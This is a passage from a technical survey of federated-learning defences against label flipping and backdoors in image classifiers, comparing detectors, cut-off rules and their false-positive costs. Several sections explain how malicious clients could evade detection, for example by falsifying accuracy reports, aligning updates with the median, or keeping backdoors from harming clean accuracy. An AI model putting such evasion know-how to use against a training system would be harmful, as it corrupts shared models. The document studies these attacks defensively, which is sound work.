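The result changes if some class uses the third feature. If we add a class "line" with the row $(0,0,2)$ and the average embedding $(0,0,3)$, the clean head scores this embedding 6 as a line and 0 as a donut. The backdoored head scores it 27 as a donut, and its deviance on "line" is about 42. DevGuard can therefore detect a backdoor when the trigger moves embeddings in a direction along which the classes differ. Triggers made of natural features are more likely to do this than a small corner patch. Yan and colleagues describe the threat as "semantic backdoors", which may explain why a test on class representations worked for them.

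A server may also be able to detect a backdoor while the head is still learning it. Suppose a fifth of a client's stars carry the trigger and the label "donut", but the backbone barely responds to the trigger. The head can't separate the triggered stars from the clean ones, so its best fit gives every star a donut probability of about 0.2. For clean stars, the probability of the correct class falls from, say, 0.98 to 0.80, and the deviance rises from 0.04 to 0.45. The formula as printed would incorrectly fall, from −0.13 to −0.36. Once the head learns to separate triggered stars from clean ones, the clean predictions recover and the signal disappears. In the sketch experiment with ten malicious clients, accuracy followed this pattern, dipping by round 10 and then recovering while the backdoor grew stronger.

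Deviance is therefore most sensitive to backdoors that don't work yet. This could still help a server that permanently excludes the clients it catches early, but a server that judges each round separately would readmit attackers as their backdoors improved.

### FLShield

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed judging clients class by class, for ordinary training of the whole model. Its reference inputs are the clients' own real examples. The server sends candidate models to clients acting as validators, which test the models on their own data and report the results.

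Validators report a quantity called loss impact per class (LIPC). For a candidate model $E$, a validator $v$ and a class $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{LIPC}_c(E, v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D_v,\ y=c}\big[L(\theta_t; x, y) - L(E; x, y)\big],$$

where $D_v$ is the validator's data, $\theta_t$ is the previous global model and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. A positive value means that the candidate does better on class $c$ than the previous model. Since deviance is twice the cross-entropy, LIPC is half the drop in average deviance. Subtracting the old model's loss means that a class on which every model does badly doesn't make a candidate look malicious.

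Calculating the loss separately for each class makes validators with different data easier to compare. If one validator has mostly suns and another mostly smiley faces, their overall losses will differ even for the same model. Kabir and colleagues found that honest validators reported consistent per-class results on non-IID data. This consistency also helps the server filter out false reports from malicious validators.

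The server ranks the candidates by their lowest LIPC over the classes and selects clients from the top half. The lowest value shows damage to a single class that an average can hide. Suppose the previous global model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 in each of 100 classes, and a label flipper's model raises this to 0.95 in 99 classes but lowers it to 0.10 in the other. Its LIPC is about 0.05 for each of the 99 classes and −2.20 for the other. The average is 0.03, which makes the poisoned model look like an improvement.

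DevGuard adds up the classes and doesn't have this safeguard. In the same example, the flipper's total deviance is 14.8, whereas that of an honest head that stayed at 0.90 on every class is 21.1. A plain sum would therefore rank the honest client as more suspicious. One way to counter this is to give extra weight to very bad predictions, as the factor $\ln x$ seems intended to do. With the minimum, however, a single noisy class can decide a model's rank, for example if a validator has only a few samples of it.

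Validators never receive an individual client's model, since that could let them reconstruct its training data. They test blends called representative models. One version creates a blend for each client:

$$E_k = \theta_t + (1-\tau)\Delta_k + \tau\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne k} a_{kj}\Delta_j}{\sum_{j\ne k} a_{kj}}, \qquad a_{kj} = \mathrm{sim}(\Delta_k,\Delta_j)\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}.$$

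Client $k$'s own update has a weight of $1-\tau$. The other clients' updates make up the remaining $\tau$, with more weight on those that are shorter and more similar to client $k$'s. For large federations, Kabir and colleagues recommend grouping clients with similar updates and testing one average model per group, which takes less computation.

Blending also helps honest clients with narrow data, because the other updates fill in classes missing from their own data. With a linear head, blending the updates blends the class scores in the same proportions, so it also dilutes the errors of a malicious head. The method depends on malicious updates mixing mainly with one another. If an attacker's update resembles honest ones, blending dilutes its errors and adds some of them to the honest clients' blends.

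Kabir and colleagues report that FLShield stopped untargeted attacks, label flipping and backdoors, including attacks designed to evade it. But *FedSurrogate* (2026) found that FLShield did almost nothing to stop backdoors on handwritten digits. Clients almost certainly trained whole models in these tests, since FedSurrogate's own defence compares layers. Across three backdoor attacks, the attack success rate averaged 99.6% under FLShield and 99.7% under plain FedAvg. Accuracy on clean digits was 99.2% with either method, so the backdoors seem to have done almost no damage that validators could measure on clean data.

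The same attacks did leave traces in the updates. FoolsGold, which compares clients' updates, reduced the average ASR to 2.6%, and FLAME, which clusters them, reduced it to 0.1%. FLAME also stopped the backdoors on the harder datasets, but it removed so many updates that accuracy fell by 4.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.93 points on CIFAR-100. These results favour checking both the weights and the predictions. Yan and colleagues found that, on frozen backbones, FLShield did better than FLAIR and FedRoLA but worse than FedRACE. The backdoors in their tests may have disturbed clean predictions more than the backdoors on handwritten digits did.

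### SafeFL and synthetic reference data

A server with neither a root dataset nor trustworthy validators can generate its own reference data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with SafeFL, a method designed for whole models. During the first rounds, the server clusters the clients' models and averages only those in the largest cluster. This produces a series of global models that should be mostly free of poison.

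The server then picks an earlier and a later global model from the series. It creates synthetic inputs and labels and adjusts them so that training the earlier model on them gives a model close to the later one. The synthetic examples only have to produce different losses for honest and malicious models, so they don't need to resemble the clients' data.

SafeFL-CL clusters the clients by these losses and flags the outliers. SafeFL-ML accepts a client only if its loss is below the median, so it flags at least half of the clients in every round. With 20 malicious clients among 100, it flags at least 30 of the 80 honest ones even if it catches every attacker, which is an FPR of 37.5%. Without an attack, the FPR is at least 50%, although one of Dou and colleagues' aims was for their detector not to remove honest clients in that case.

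Each client gets a single loss averaged over all the synthetic data, so damage to one class can have little effect on it, as in the example with 100 classes. Because the synthetic examples have labels, a server could instead calculate a loss for each class and score the client by the highest one.

SafeFL would need less computation with a frozen backbone, because the server could generate embeddings instead of images. But two of its assumptions would become less reliable. The first rounds rely on honest updates forming the largest cluster, which non-IID data can prevent. If poisoned updates get into the early models, the synthetic data will reproduce their effect, and poisoned heads will have a low loss on it. SafeFL also learns from how the global model changes, but a head that starts close to its final accuracy may change very little, and much of that change could be noise.

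*SD-CSFL* (2026) also uses a synthetic dataset that is independent of the clients, but bases its score on entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, which measures how uncertain a prediction is and requires no label. But a confident mistake has the same entropy as an equally confident correct answer. Suppose one head gives a circle the probabilities $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ and another, with two rows swapped, gives it $(0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.11, but the deviance is 0.04 for the first head and 9.21 for the second. A score based on entropy alone would miss the swapped rows, as TinyGuard's statistics do.

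In *FedGuard* (2025), the server supplies a small batch of examples that every client must include in its training. The server then checks how confident each returned model is on that batch, assuming that poisoned models will be less confident. This should expose a client that sends random numbers or reverses its update. A client planting a backdoor can train on both the batch and its own triggered images, so its model's confidence on the batch may not drop.

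### What each method requires

DevGuard requires all clients to use the same features, which a frozen backbone provides. It also requires a trustworthy vector for every class, which must be obtained separately. SafeFL requires no examples, but it needs several early rounds that are mostly free of poisoning, and it can't judge clients by their loss until those rounds are over.

FLShield requires honest validators who between them have examples of every class. Each validator also has to download the candidate models, but this adds little communication when the backbone is frozen. In the sketch federation, ten candidate heads would take up about 500 KiB, compared with 37 MiB for ten full models.

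In return, FLShield can test heads on real cases of a disease that the server has never seen, as long as some hospitals in the federation have them. If only one hospital has such cases, it could flip all their labels and then, as a validator, report that its own head had improved on the disease, and nobody could check that report.

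## How can a detector tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one?

An honest client whose data the model often misclassifies can look much like an attacker. Suppose the global model correctly classifies 90% of cars and 50% of cats, and mistakes 10% of cars for cats. Client A has 80 cars and 20 cats, client B has 20 cars and 80 cats, and both label everything correctly. The model gets 82% of A's images right but 58% of B's. Client C has the same images as A but relabels 30 of its cars as cats. The model's predictions match C's labels for 45 of the 50 cars still labeled as cars, 10 of the 20 real cats and 3 of the 30 relabeled cars, so C's accuracy is also 58%. A server that compared only overall accuracy could not tell the honest client B from the label flipper C.

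Flagging B would harm both B and the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to a client's reputation, exclusion from later tasks and lost payments, and asks developers to weigh these against the risk of missing an attacker. The model would lose B's cat images, the ones it most needs to learn from.

### Comparing clients by raw accuracy

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against label flipping. As a first step, before training, each client tests the global model on its own labelled data and reports the accuracy to the server. The global model learns mostly from honest labels, so its predictions should differ from flipped ones.

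In an early version, the report was a single number, the client's accuracy $a_k$. Every client started with a trust score $T_k$ of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients, and in each round the server compared $a_k$ with the average $\bar a$ over the clients still in the federation:

$$T_k \leftarrow T_k \pm \eta\,(a_k - \bar a)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.1.$$

Clients above the average gained trust and clients below it lost trust. The server set negative scores to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and used them as weights when it averaged the clients' models. From the third round on, it also flagged any client whose trust was below 0.0005, and it permanently excluded clients that received six flags, not necessarily in a row.

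Because the difference is squared, small differences have little effect at first. With 20 clients, each starts with a trust of 0.05. Ignoring the rescaling, a client 30 points below the average loses 0.009 per round and is excluded by round 11. A client eight points below loses only 0.00064 per round but is still excluded around round 83, even if it is honest and merely has difficult data.

The early version still did well on mildly non-IID data. Rahman and colleagues trained a whole network on handwritten digits divided among 100 clients at $\alpha = 1$, and 40 of the clients swapped their labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). Accuracy with the early version averaged 96.8% over 200 rounds, compared with 54.0% with FedAvg.

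In a later CIFAR-10 test with no attackers, severe data skew caused a server using raw accuracy reports to exclude an average of 18.3 of 20 honest clients, a false positive rate of 91.5%.

Excluding a client with below-average accuracy raises the average, which can make the remaining honest clients look worse. Suppose four honest clients have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, for an average of 75%. If the server excludes the client at 60%, the average rises to 80%, and the client at 70% is now ten points below it instead of five, which quadruples its penalty. If the server then excludes that client too, the average rises to 85%. The client at 80% started five points above the average and is now five points below it, though its data and accuracy haven't changed. Exclusions can also change the accuracies. If the excluded clients had most of the cat images, the model gets worse at recognizing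 cats, and any remaining client with cat images falls further behind.

### Allowing for each client's mix of classes

The revised version of AntiFLipper compares each client with the accuracy one would expect for its own mix of classes. A client now reports two counts per class: $n_{k,c}$, the number of its examples labelled $c$, and $g_{k,c}$, the number of those that the global model classifies as $c$. The server pools the counts, giving more weight to trusted clients, to estimate how accurate the model is on each class:

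$$\hat A_c = \frac{\sum_k T_k\, g_{k,c}}{\sum_k T_k\, n_{k,c}}.$$

It then subtracts the client's expected accuracy from its reported accuracy:

$$r_k = a_k - \sum_c \frac{n_{k,c}}{n_k}\,\hat A_c.$$

The result, $r_k$, is the client's residual. For the three clients above, with the true accuracies of 90% for cars and 50% for cats as $\hat A_c$, the residuals are:

| Client | Labelled "car" (model agrees) | Labelled "cat" (model agrees) | Reported accuracy | Expected accuracy | Residual |
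|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest, mostly cars | 80 (72) | 20 (10) | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| B, honest, mostly cats | 20 (18) | 80 (40) | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| C, 30 cars relabelled | 50 (45) | 50 (13) | 58% | 70% | −12 points |

B and C reported the same accuracy, but only C has a negative residual. C relabelled 30% of its images as cats, and the model predicts "cat" for 10% of those images, compared with 50% of real cat images, so C's residual is −0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = −0.12. If the residual replaced the deviation from the average in the trust rule above, the rule would exclude C by about round 40 and B would lose no trust.

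In practice the server doesn't know the true accuracies, and C's false labels distort the estimate. If the server pools the three clients' counts with equal trust, the model's predictions match only 63 of the 150 cat labels, so the estimated accuracy on cats is 42%. C's residual shrinks to −8 points, while A's rises to 1.6 and B's to 6.4. The order is still right, and the estimate improves as the server trusts C less. But an attacker with most of the examples of a class pulls the estimate down towards its own accuracy. If it were the only client with examples labelled "cat", its expected and reported accuracies on that class would be identical, so its false labels would not show in the residual.

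The correction also assumes that the model is equally accurate on a given class wherever the images come from. This assumption fails for a hospital with an old scanner, because its images are harder to classify than other hospitals' images of the same disease.

### When attackers lie about their accuracy

An attacker can test the global model on its original labels, report those results and then train on flipped ones. The early version ruled this out by assuming that a protected program on the client's device ran both the test and the training. The revised version drops that assumption. Rahman and colleagues prove that, as long as the global model has learned nothing from the attacker's flipped labels, a false report has the same distribution as an honest client's, so a detector that sees only reports can do no better than guessing. In the first round, this condition holds exactly. Afterwards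 the model has learned a little from the flipped labels, so it may do slightly worse on the attacker's original ones.

The server therefore also checks the direction of each client's change to the last layer. It measures how closely each change aligns with the coordinate-wise median of all the clients' changes. This resembles FLTrust, except that the reference comes from the clients instead of a root dataset. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, every coordinate of the median lies within the range of the honest clients' values.

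The cut-off depends on how much the clients' similarities vary. The server measures this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the similarities from their median. A few extreme values hardly affect it. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for bell-shaped data, and AntiFLipper flags clients whose similarity falls three scaled MADs below the median.

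Suppose five honest clients have cosine similarities of 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.48, and two attackers have −0.20 and −0.25. The median is 0.52 and the MAD is 0.06, so with the usual scaling the cut-off is about 0.25, and the server flags only the attackers. Now suppose the honest clients have very different data from one another and their similarities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while the attackers' stay the same. The median falls to 0.2, the MAD rises to 0.4, and the cut-off becomes about −1.6. Since no cosine similarity can be below −1, the server cannot flag anyone.

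AntiFLipper has two safeguards against mistakes. First, the server excludes a client only after the client has accumulated flags over several rounds. This protects only against occasional errors, because an honest client with a 5% chance of a false flag in each round would still have a 38% chance of collecting six flags within 100 rounds. Second, the server always keeps at least 60% of the clients in the federation, so a cascade of exclusions has to stop at eight of 20 clients.

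### How well AntiFLipper works

Rahman and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which flipped all their labels. On moderately skewed data, the model reached 72.0% accuracy with AntiFLipper and 69.2% with the best of six other defences. AntiFLipper excluded every attacker and no honest clients. It did the same when attackers flipped only some of their labels, when they falsified their reports, and when only half the clients took part in each round.

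The perfect FPR in these tests is partly due to the cap, which allows eight exclusions. There were eight attackers, so once the server had removed them all, it could not have removed an honest client. The result still shows that the attackers reached the limit before any honest client did. The test without attackers is better evidence, because the cap would have allowed eight wrongful exclusions. On the severely skewed data where detection using raw reports had removed 18.3 clients, detection using the residual removed none.

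Under severe skew, AntiFLipper was still less accurate than FedAvg when there were no attackers (54.3% versus 57.6%). It had excluded no clients, so the loss probably comes from weighting the average by trust instead of by number of examples. Rahman and colleagues have not tested weighting by both.

When attackers reported honestly, AntiFLipper found 23 of the 24 under severe skew (three runs with eight attackers each), though it took more rounds than under moderate skew. In every run, the attack success rate was also lower with AntiFLipper than with any other defence.

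When the attackers falsified their reports under severe skew, the detector found one of 24. Rahman and colleagues explain that the correction for class mix, which protects honest clients, also hides the attackers in this case. Any damage the flipped labels do to the model shows up in the pooled accuracy of a class as well as in the attacker's report, especially if the attacker has much of that class. The direction check helps little if honest clients' updates already point in very different directions.

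Even under moderate skew, an attacker could probably escape detection by falsifying its report and aligning its last-layer change with the median. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not test attackers who cooperate. The per-class counts also reveal to the server what each client's data contain. Secure aggregation could hide each client's counts, because the server needs only the pooled totals and each client could then calculate its own residual. Rahman and colleagues have not implemented this version.

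### Clients with unusually difficult images

*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) considers honest clients with unusual data, such as a hospital with an old scanner. In its experiments, some clients have images with added noise and others have wrong labels. Both kinds of client have a high loss, so a server that excludes high-loss clients removes the noisy images along with the wrong labels. If the server instead gives these clients extra weight, as fairness methods do, the wrong labels have more influence on the model.

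Their solution is to measure how difficult a client's images are without using its labels. The client groups its images into clusters by their features and calculates a dispersion score,

$$S = \ln \frac{\sum_j m_j \lVert \mu - \mu_j\rVert^2}{C-1},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of images in cluster $j$, $\mu_j$ is their average feature vector, $\mu$ is the average over all the client's images and $C$ is the number of classes. A high score means that the model separates the images well, so the loss should be low. Noisy images have a low score and a high loss, which is consistent. Wrong labels raise the loss without changing the images, so a mislabelling client has a higher loss than its score would suggest.

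The server fits a three-component Gaussian mixture to the clients' loss and dispersion. It assumes that clients in the cluster whose loss is too high for its dispersion have mislabelled data. It can drop those clients, and it gives extra weight to the remaining clients with low dispersion.

Wu and colleagues tested this by training a whole ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the 50 clients had noisy images and another 20% had wrong labels on all their images. The method reached 79.8% accuracy on noisy test images, compared with 64.0% for FedAvg and 76.5% for the best combination of existing methods. Its accuracy fell to 67.8% without the extra weight for difficult images and to 71.0% without the step that drops clients with wrong labels. On brain scans, with fewer mislabelling clients, it reached 80.2% on noisy images, compared with 74.4% for FedAvg.

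In these tests, only clients with ordinary images had wrong labels, and the main experiments divided the classes among clients at random. A client with a single class could have low dispersion whatever the quality of its images, because they lie close together. If it flipped all its labels, its high loss and low dispersion would look like difficult data, and it might get extra weight instead of being excluded. The rule for identifying the mislabelled cluster also seems to pick one of the three clusters even if every label is correct. Clients calculate their own loss and dispersion, so an attacker can falsify both.

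### Clients with a class that nobody else has

The hardest client to protect is one that holds a class no other client has, because the server has no other client to compare it with. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that Krum may switch between groups of honest clients that hold different classes.

*Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how existing defences treat an unusual honest client. Ten clients trained a whole network on handwritten digits. One honest client had all the zeros, two clients were malicious, and the other seven had only digits 1 to 9. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each defence used a client's model under two attacks. In the first, the attackers relabelled everything as 9. In the second, the Fang attack, they knew the other clients' models and the defence, and designed their own models to get past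 it.

| Defence | Label flipping: ordinary | Only client with zeros | Malicious | Fang attack: ordinary | Only client with zeros | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 71% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 35% |
| FLAME | 87% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 30% |
| Filter and vote | 85% | 99% | 0% | 88% | 64% | 15% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME rejected the honest client with the zeros every time, and their models never learned to recognize a zero. Under the Fang attack, they rejected this client every time but accepted the attackers about a third of the time. An average false positive rate doesn't show this kind of failure. In the label-flipping test, FLAME rejected honest clients about 24% of the time overall, but it rejected the client with the zeros 100% of the time.

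The last row shows Jiang and colleagues' own method, which can readmit rejected clients. The server first keeps the five models closest to the others, as Multi-Krum does. The clients then test each rejected model on their own test data, and the server brings it back if more than half of them find it at least as accurate as the global model. The server uses a learned rule to set the weight of each readmitted model. Accuracy on all digits was about seven points higher than with Multi-Krum or FLAME.

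The vote worked because every client could test for zeros. Jiang and colleagues had taken examples of all the digits from a small outside dataset and added them to each client's test data, so the method needs something much like a root dataset. Without those examples, most voters would have seen no benefit in a model that had learned zeros, and might have rejected it.

*EnCAgg* (2026) recovers honest outliers using a few clients that the server already knows to be honest. It generates artificial updates along the edge of the honest cluster and clusters them with the real ones, so that honest updates just outside the edge can join the cluster. This should help somewhat unusual clients, but a client with its own class may be too far away for the artificial updates to reach, unless one of the known honest clients also has that class.

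### What a frozen backbone would change

AntiFLipper should be easy to use when clients train only the head, because testing the global model on stored embeddings takes almost no compute. The direction check already uses only the last layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that layer has 5,130 parameters and is the head that a client would return.

A head that starts out accurate should also make the residual useful from the first round. In the sketch federation, a client that flipped all its labels and reported honestly would immediately have a residual far below zero. A few flipped labels would be as hard to detect in the residual as in the weights. In the run with a single label flipper, the attacker's residual would have been at most 2.6 points below zero.

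The same head would make false reports harder to expose. If its weights barely change during training, the flipped labels have little effect on the global model, and an attacker's false report is then indistinguishable from an honest one. The server would have to depend on the direction check. FLTrust's average trust scores in the sketch federation suggest that direction provides some information about which clients are malicious, but they don't show whether a cut-off based on the MAD would separate individual clients.

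A provider with a root dataset could use it to measure the accuracy on each class, which would stop attackers from distorting the estimate. But the root data would have to be as difficult as the clients' data. In the sketch federation, a root dataset as easy as the general evaluation set would give honest clients an average residual of about −7 points, because the initial model's accuracy was that much lower on their drawings than on the evaluation set.

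Freezing the backbone fixes the features, so a client's dispersion in FedPCA could change only if its images were grouped differently. The score would also stay low for images that the backbone represents poorly, such as scans from a machine unlike any in its pretraining data, no matter how well the head learned to classify them.

AntiFLipper does not cover backdoors, and the residual would be a poor way to detect them. In the sketch experiment, malicious clients put the trigger on 20% of their drawings and labelled them "donut". If the head recognizes 90% of real donuts and almost never classifies a triggered drawing as a donut, an attacker who reports honestly has a residual of about −18 points, given an accurate reference. Once the attack success rate reaches 31%, as it did with five attackers under FedAvg, the head's predictions match more of the false labels and the residual shrinks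 to about −12 points. An attacker who reports results only for clean drawings has no negative residual at any stage.

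## Where should the cut-off lie, and what does voting add?

Distances, deviances and residuals only rank the clients. The server also needs a cut-off to decide which ones to exclude, and a good ranking is of little use if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

### Removing a preset number of clients

The simplest rule is to remove the $m$ most suspicious clients in every round. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and $m$ is smaller than $f$, the server catches at most a fraction $m/f$ of the malicious clients. If $m$ is larger than $f$, it flags at least a fraction $(m-f)/(n-f)$ of the honest clients, even with a perfect ranking. With 20 clients, two of them malicious, removing eight gives a false positive rate of at least 6/18, or 33%.

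Many robust aggregation rules also depend on an assumed number of attackers, $\hat f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs. They compare the server's aggregate $A$ with the average honest update $\bar\Delta_H$, where $H$ is the set of honest clients:

$$\lVert A - \bar\Delta_H\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\lVert \Delta_k - \bar\Delta_H\rVert^2.$$

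The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, so a small $\kappa$ means a robust rule.

If the server assumes too few attackers, the error may have no limit. Suppose it uses a trimmed mean for ten clients and drops the two highest and two lowest values of each weight. Three attackers send 1,000 where honest clients send values near zero. One of the attackers' values is left among the remaining six and raises the average to about 167. If the attackers sent a million instead, the average would be about 167,000.

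Assuming too many attackers is less dangerous but has a cost of its own. Chen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is then at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

With 20 clients and two attackers, the minimum $\kappa$ is 0.125 if the server assumes two attackers and 0.8 if it assumes eight. Even with no attackers, it is 0.67 for a server that assumes eight. The paper also constructs a rule whose $\kappa$ is never more than 84 times the minimum. The formula therefore shows how the worst-case error grows, but is a much weaker guide to its actual size. Because $\kappa$ multiplies the variance among honest clients, overestimating the number of attackers matters little when clients have similar data and a lot when they don't. The analysis covers only untargeted attacks.

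Knowing the exact number of attackers doesn't help if the ranking is poor. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Multi-Krum on whole models with 24 clients, including three malicious ones that kept their models close to the global one. On IID house numbers, Multi-Krum had a TPR of 8% and an FPR of 13.1%, which works out at almost exactly three flagged clients per round. Picking three clients at random would have given a TPR of 12.5%.

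### The three-sigma rule

A server can avoid guessing the number of attackers by flagging every client whose score is far above the average. The three-sigma rule puts the cut-off three standard deviations above the mean. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use a general version, $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, in a defence called CustodianFL. A client's score $L$ is the distance between its model and the last global model. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of flagging an honest client is

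$$P(L > \mu+\lambda\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

At $\lambda = 3$ the bound is about 0.15%. The next table compares it with the exact normal probability and the one-sided Chebyshev bound, $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, which holds for any distribution.

| $\lambda$ | Published bound | Exact, if normal | Guarantee for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 31% | 80% |
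| 1 | 24% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.13% | 10% |

Most of the protection at three sigma therefore comes from assuming that scores are normally distributed. In the proof, each parameter's deviation from the global model is random noise around zero. If that noise were independent and equally large for every parameter, honest clients would have almost identical scores. For the sketch federation's head, with 12,810 parameters, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 0.6% of their mean. But clients with different class mixes change the head in different directions and by different amounts, so their scores are likely to vary far more.

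Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem makes local models roughly normally distributed even on non-IID data, especially with at least 30 clients. But the theorem applies to sums and averages of many independent quantities, so adding clients makes their average score more nearly normal without changing the distribution of any one client's score.

A second problem arises because the server calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from all the scores, including the attackers'. Extreme scores raise both, and the cut-off moves up with them. If $f$ attackers share one score and the honest clients share a lower one, each attacker lies

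$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-f)(n-1)}{f\,n}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, no matter how large the gap is. For one attacker among ten clients this is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can never flag anyone in a federation of ten. For four attackers among ten it is only 1.16.

This probably explains why CustodianFL sets $\lambda$ to only 0.5 by default. Han and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 3 with 40% of clients malicious, and 0.5 worked best. When attackers sent random weights, this setting caught every one of them without flagging an honest client, because the attackers' extreme scores raised even $\mu + 0.5\sigma$ well above the honest scores. Without attackers, however, the same cut-off would flag about 31% of honest clients if their scores were normally distributed, so the 0.15% bound doesn't apply to the detector in these experiments.

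### Why CustodianFL first looks for an attack

CustodianFL filters only when something looks wrong, so in most rounds it removes no honest clients. Han and colleagues expect attacks to be rare in real deployments, so a filter that removes honest clients in every round would do harm for little benefit.

In the first stage, the server calculates the cosine similarity of each client's model to the last global model and to the client's own previous model. If any similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, the server runs the second stage, which applies the $\mu + \lambda\sigma$ cut-off to all clients. Otherwise it averages every model. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first stage had a success rate of at least 93% for every attack in tests with ten clients, four of them malicious.

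One unusual client is enough to start the second stage, so false alarms become more common as the federation grows. If each honest client had an independent 1% chance of falling below $\gamma$, a federation of 100 such clients would trigger filtering in 63% of attack-free rounds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each false alarm could remove about 31 honest clients.

All these experiments trained whole models from scratch, and CustodianFL by default examines only the second-to-last layer. With a single linear head on a frozen backbone, that layer never changes, so the server would have to examine the head instead. The first stage would then need a different threshold, because it compares models rather than updates, and a head that starts out accurate may change little in a round. If the update is a tenth as long as the head, the cosine similarity can't fall below 0.995, whichever way the update points.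 To bring it below 0.5, an attacker would have to send an update at least 87% as long as the head. Comparing updates would avoid this problem, but honest updates can also point in very different directions.

CustodianFL's published comparisons also favour it somewhat. In the main tests, one of the ten clients was malicious, but the version of Krum used for comparison kept only five of the ten models, so it discarded the models of at least four of the nine honest clients in every round.

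CustodianFL also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows the server ran the filter correctly without revealing anything about other clients' models. Generating a proof took 33 to 100 seconds, and checking it took 3 milliseconds. An excluded client can therefore confirm that the server followed the rule, but the rule may still have misclassified that client.

### DevGuard's adaptive threshold

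DevGuard, the detector in FedRACE, sets its cut-off by comparing possible splits of the clients' deviance scores, rather than using a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. According to the slides by Yan and colleagues, the server sorts the scores and tries every split of the list. For each split $p$, it treats the clients with lower scores as honest and those with higher scores as malicious, and estimates the two group means, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_M$, and a variance, $\sigma_p^2$. It then chooses the split with the smallest upper bound on the total misclassification rate.

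The slides don't print the bound or the assumptions behind it, but these quantities suggest a simple version. Suppose both groups have the same variance and the cut-off lies halfway between their means. A client ends up on the wrong side only if its score is at least half the gap away from its own group's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most

$$U(p) = \frac{4\sigma_p^2}{(\mu_M-\mu_B)^2}.$$

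The bound is the same for both groups, so it also applies to the total. A bound based on normal distributions would have a different value but give the same split, as long as it depended only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation.

For example, seven honest clients might score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, while three attackers score 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. At the correct split, the means are 1.5 and 5.0. The squared deviations from these means add up to 1.2, and dividing by $n - 2 = 8$ gives a variance of 0.15. The bound is 4 × 0.15 / 3.5², or 4.9%. It would be 38% if the server flagged two clients and 48% if it flagged four, so the server flags exactly the three attackers.

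Now suppose all ten clients are honest, with scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.0. The bound is lowest, at 17%, when the server flags only the client with a score of 3.0. This may be the client whose data include a rare disease or come from an old scanner.

If the client at 3.0 had a score of 1.5 instead, there would be no outlier, but the result would be worse. The lowest bound is 66%, and the server reaches it by flagging the four highest scores. (Flagging the top six gives the same bound but would break the assumption of an honest majority.)

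The procedure on the slides therefore can't return "no attackers" without an extra rule. With nobody in the malicious group, $\mu_M$ is undefined, so there is no bound to compare. The server could flag nobody when the lowest bound is above, say, 10%, which would give the right answer in all three examples. But an honest client with a score of 4.5 instead of 3.0 would lower the bound to 4.3%, below the bound in the real attack.

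That case also shows that the error rate can exceed the estimated bound, since the server would misclassify one client in ten, more than twice the 4.3% limit. Chebyshev's inequality requires the true means and variance of two existing groups, but the server estimates them after choosing the split that makes the groups look most distinct.

Other adaptive rules can leave every client unflagged. One uses the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the scores, and usually puts the cut-off 1.5 IQRs above the upper quartile. Another is AntiFLipper's MAD cut-off, applied here to high scores. The table shows which clients each rule would flag.

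| Ten clients | Three-sigma | IQR | MAD | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest, three attackers | nobody | nobody | three attackers | three attackers |
| All honest, one outlier | nobody | one honest | one honest | one honest |
| All honest, no outlier | nobody | nobody | nobody | four honest |

The IQR rule fails in the first row because more than a quarter of the clients are malicious. The upper quartile is then an attacker's score, 4.5, which raises the cut-off to 9.15. The MAD rule does best here, but it can fail when honest scores vary widely. None of the rules flags the attackers without also flagging the honest outlier, because each uses only the scores.

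*FedDLAD* (Ding et al., 2025), a defence against backdoors, adds a way to correct mistaken exclusions. It first divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group. It then applies an IQR rule within the trusted group, where few attackers should remain, and a "Pardon" module readmits honest clients from the untrusted group. The module can help an honest outlier only if it uses evidence other than the score that led to the client's exclusion.

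### Voting over random subsets

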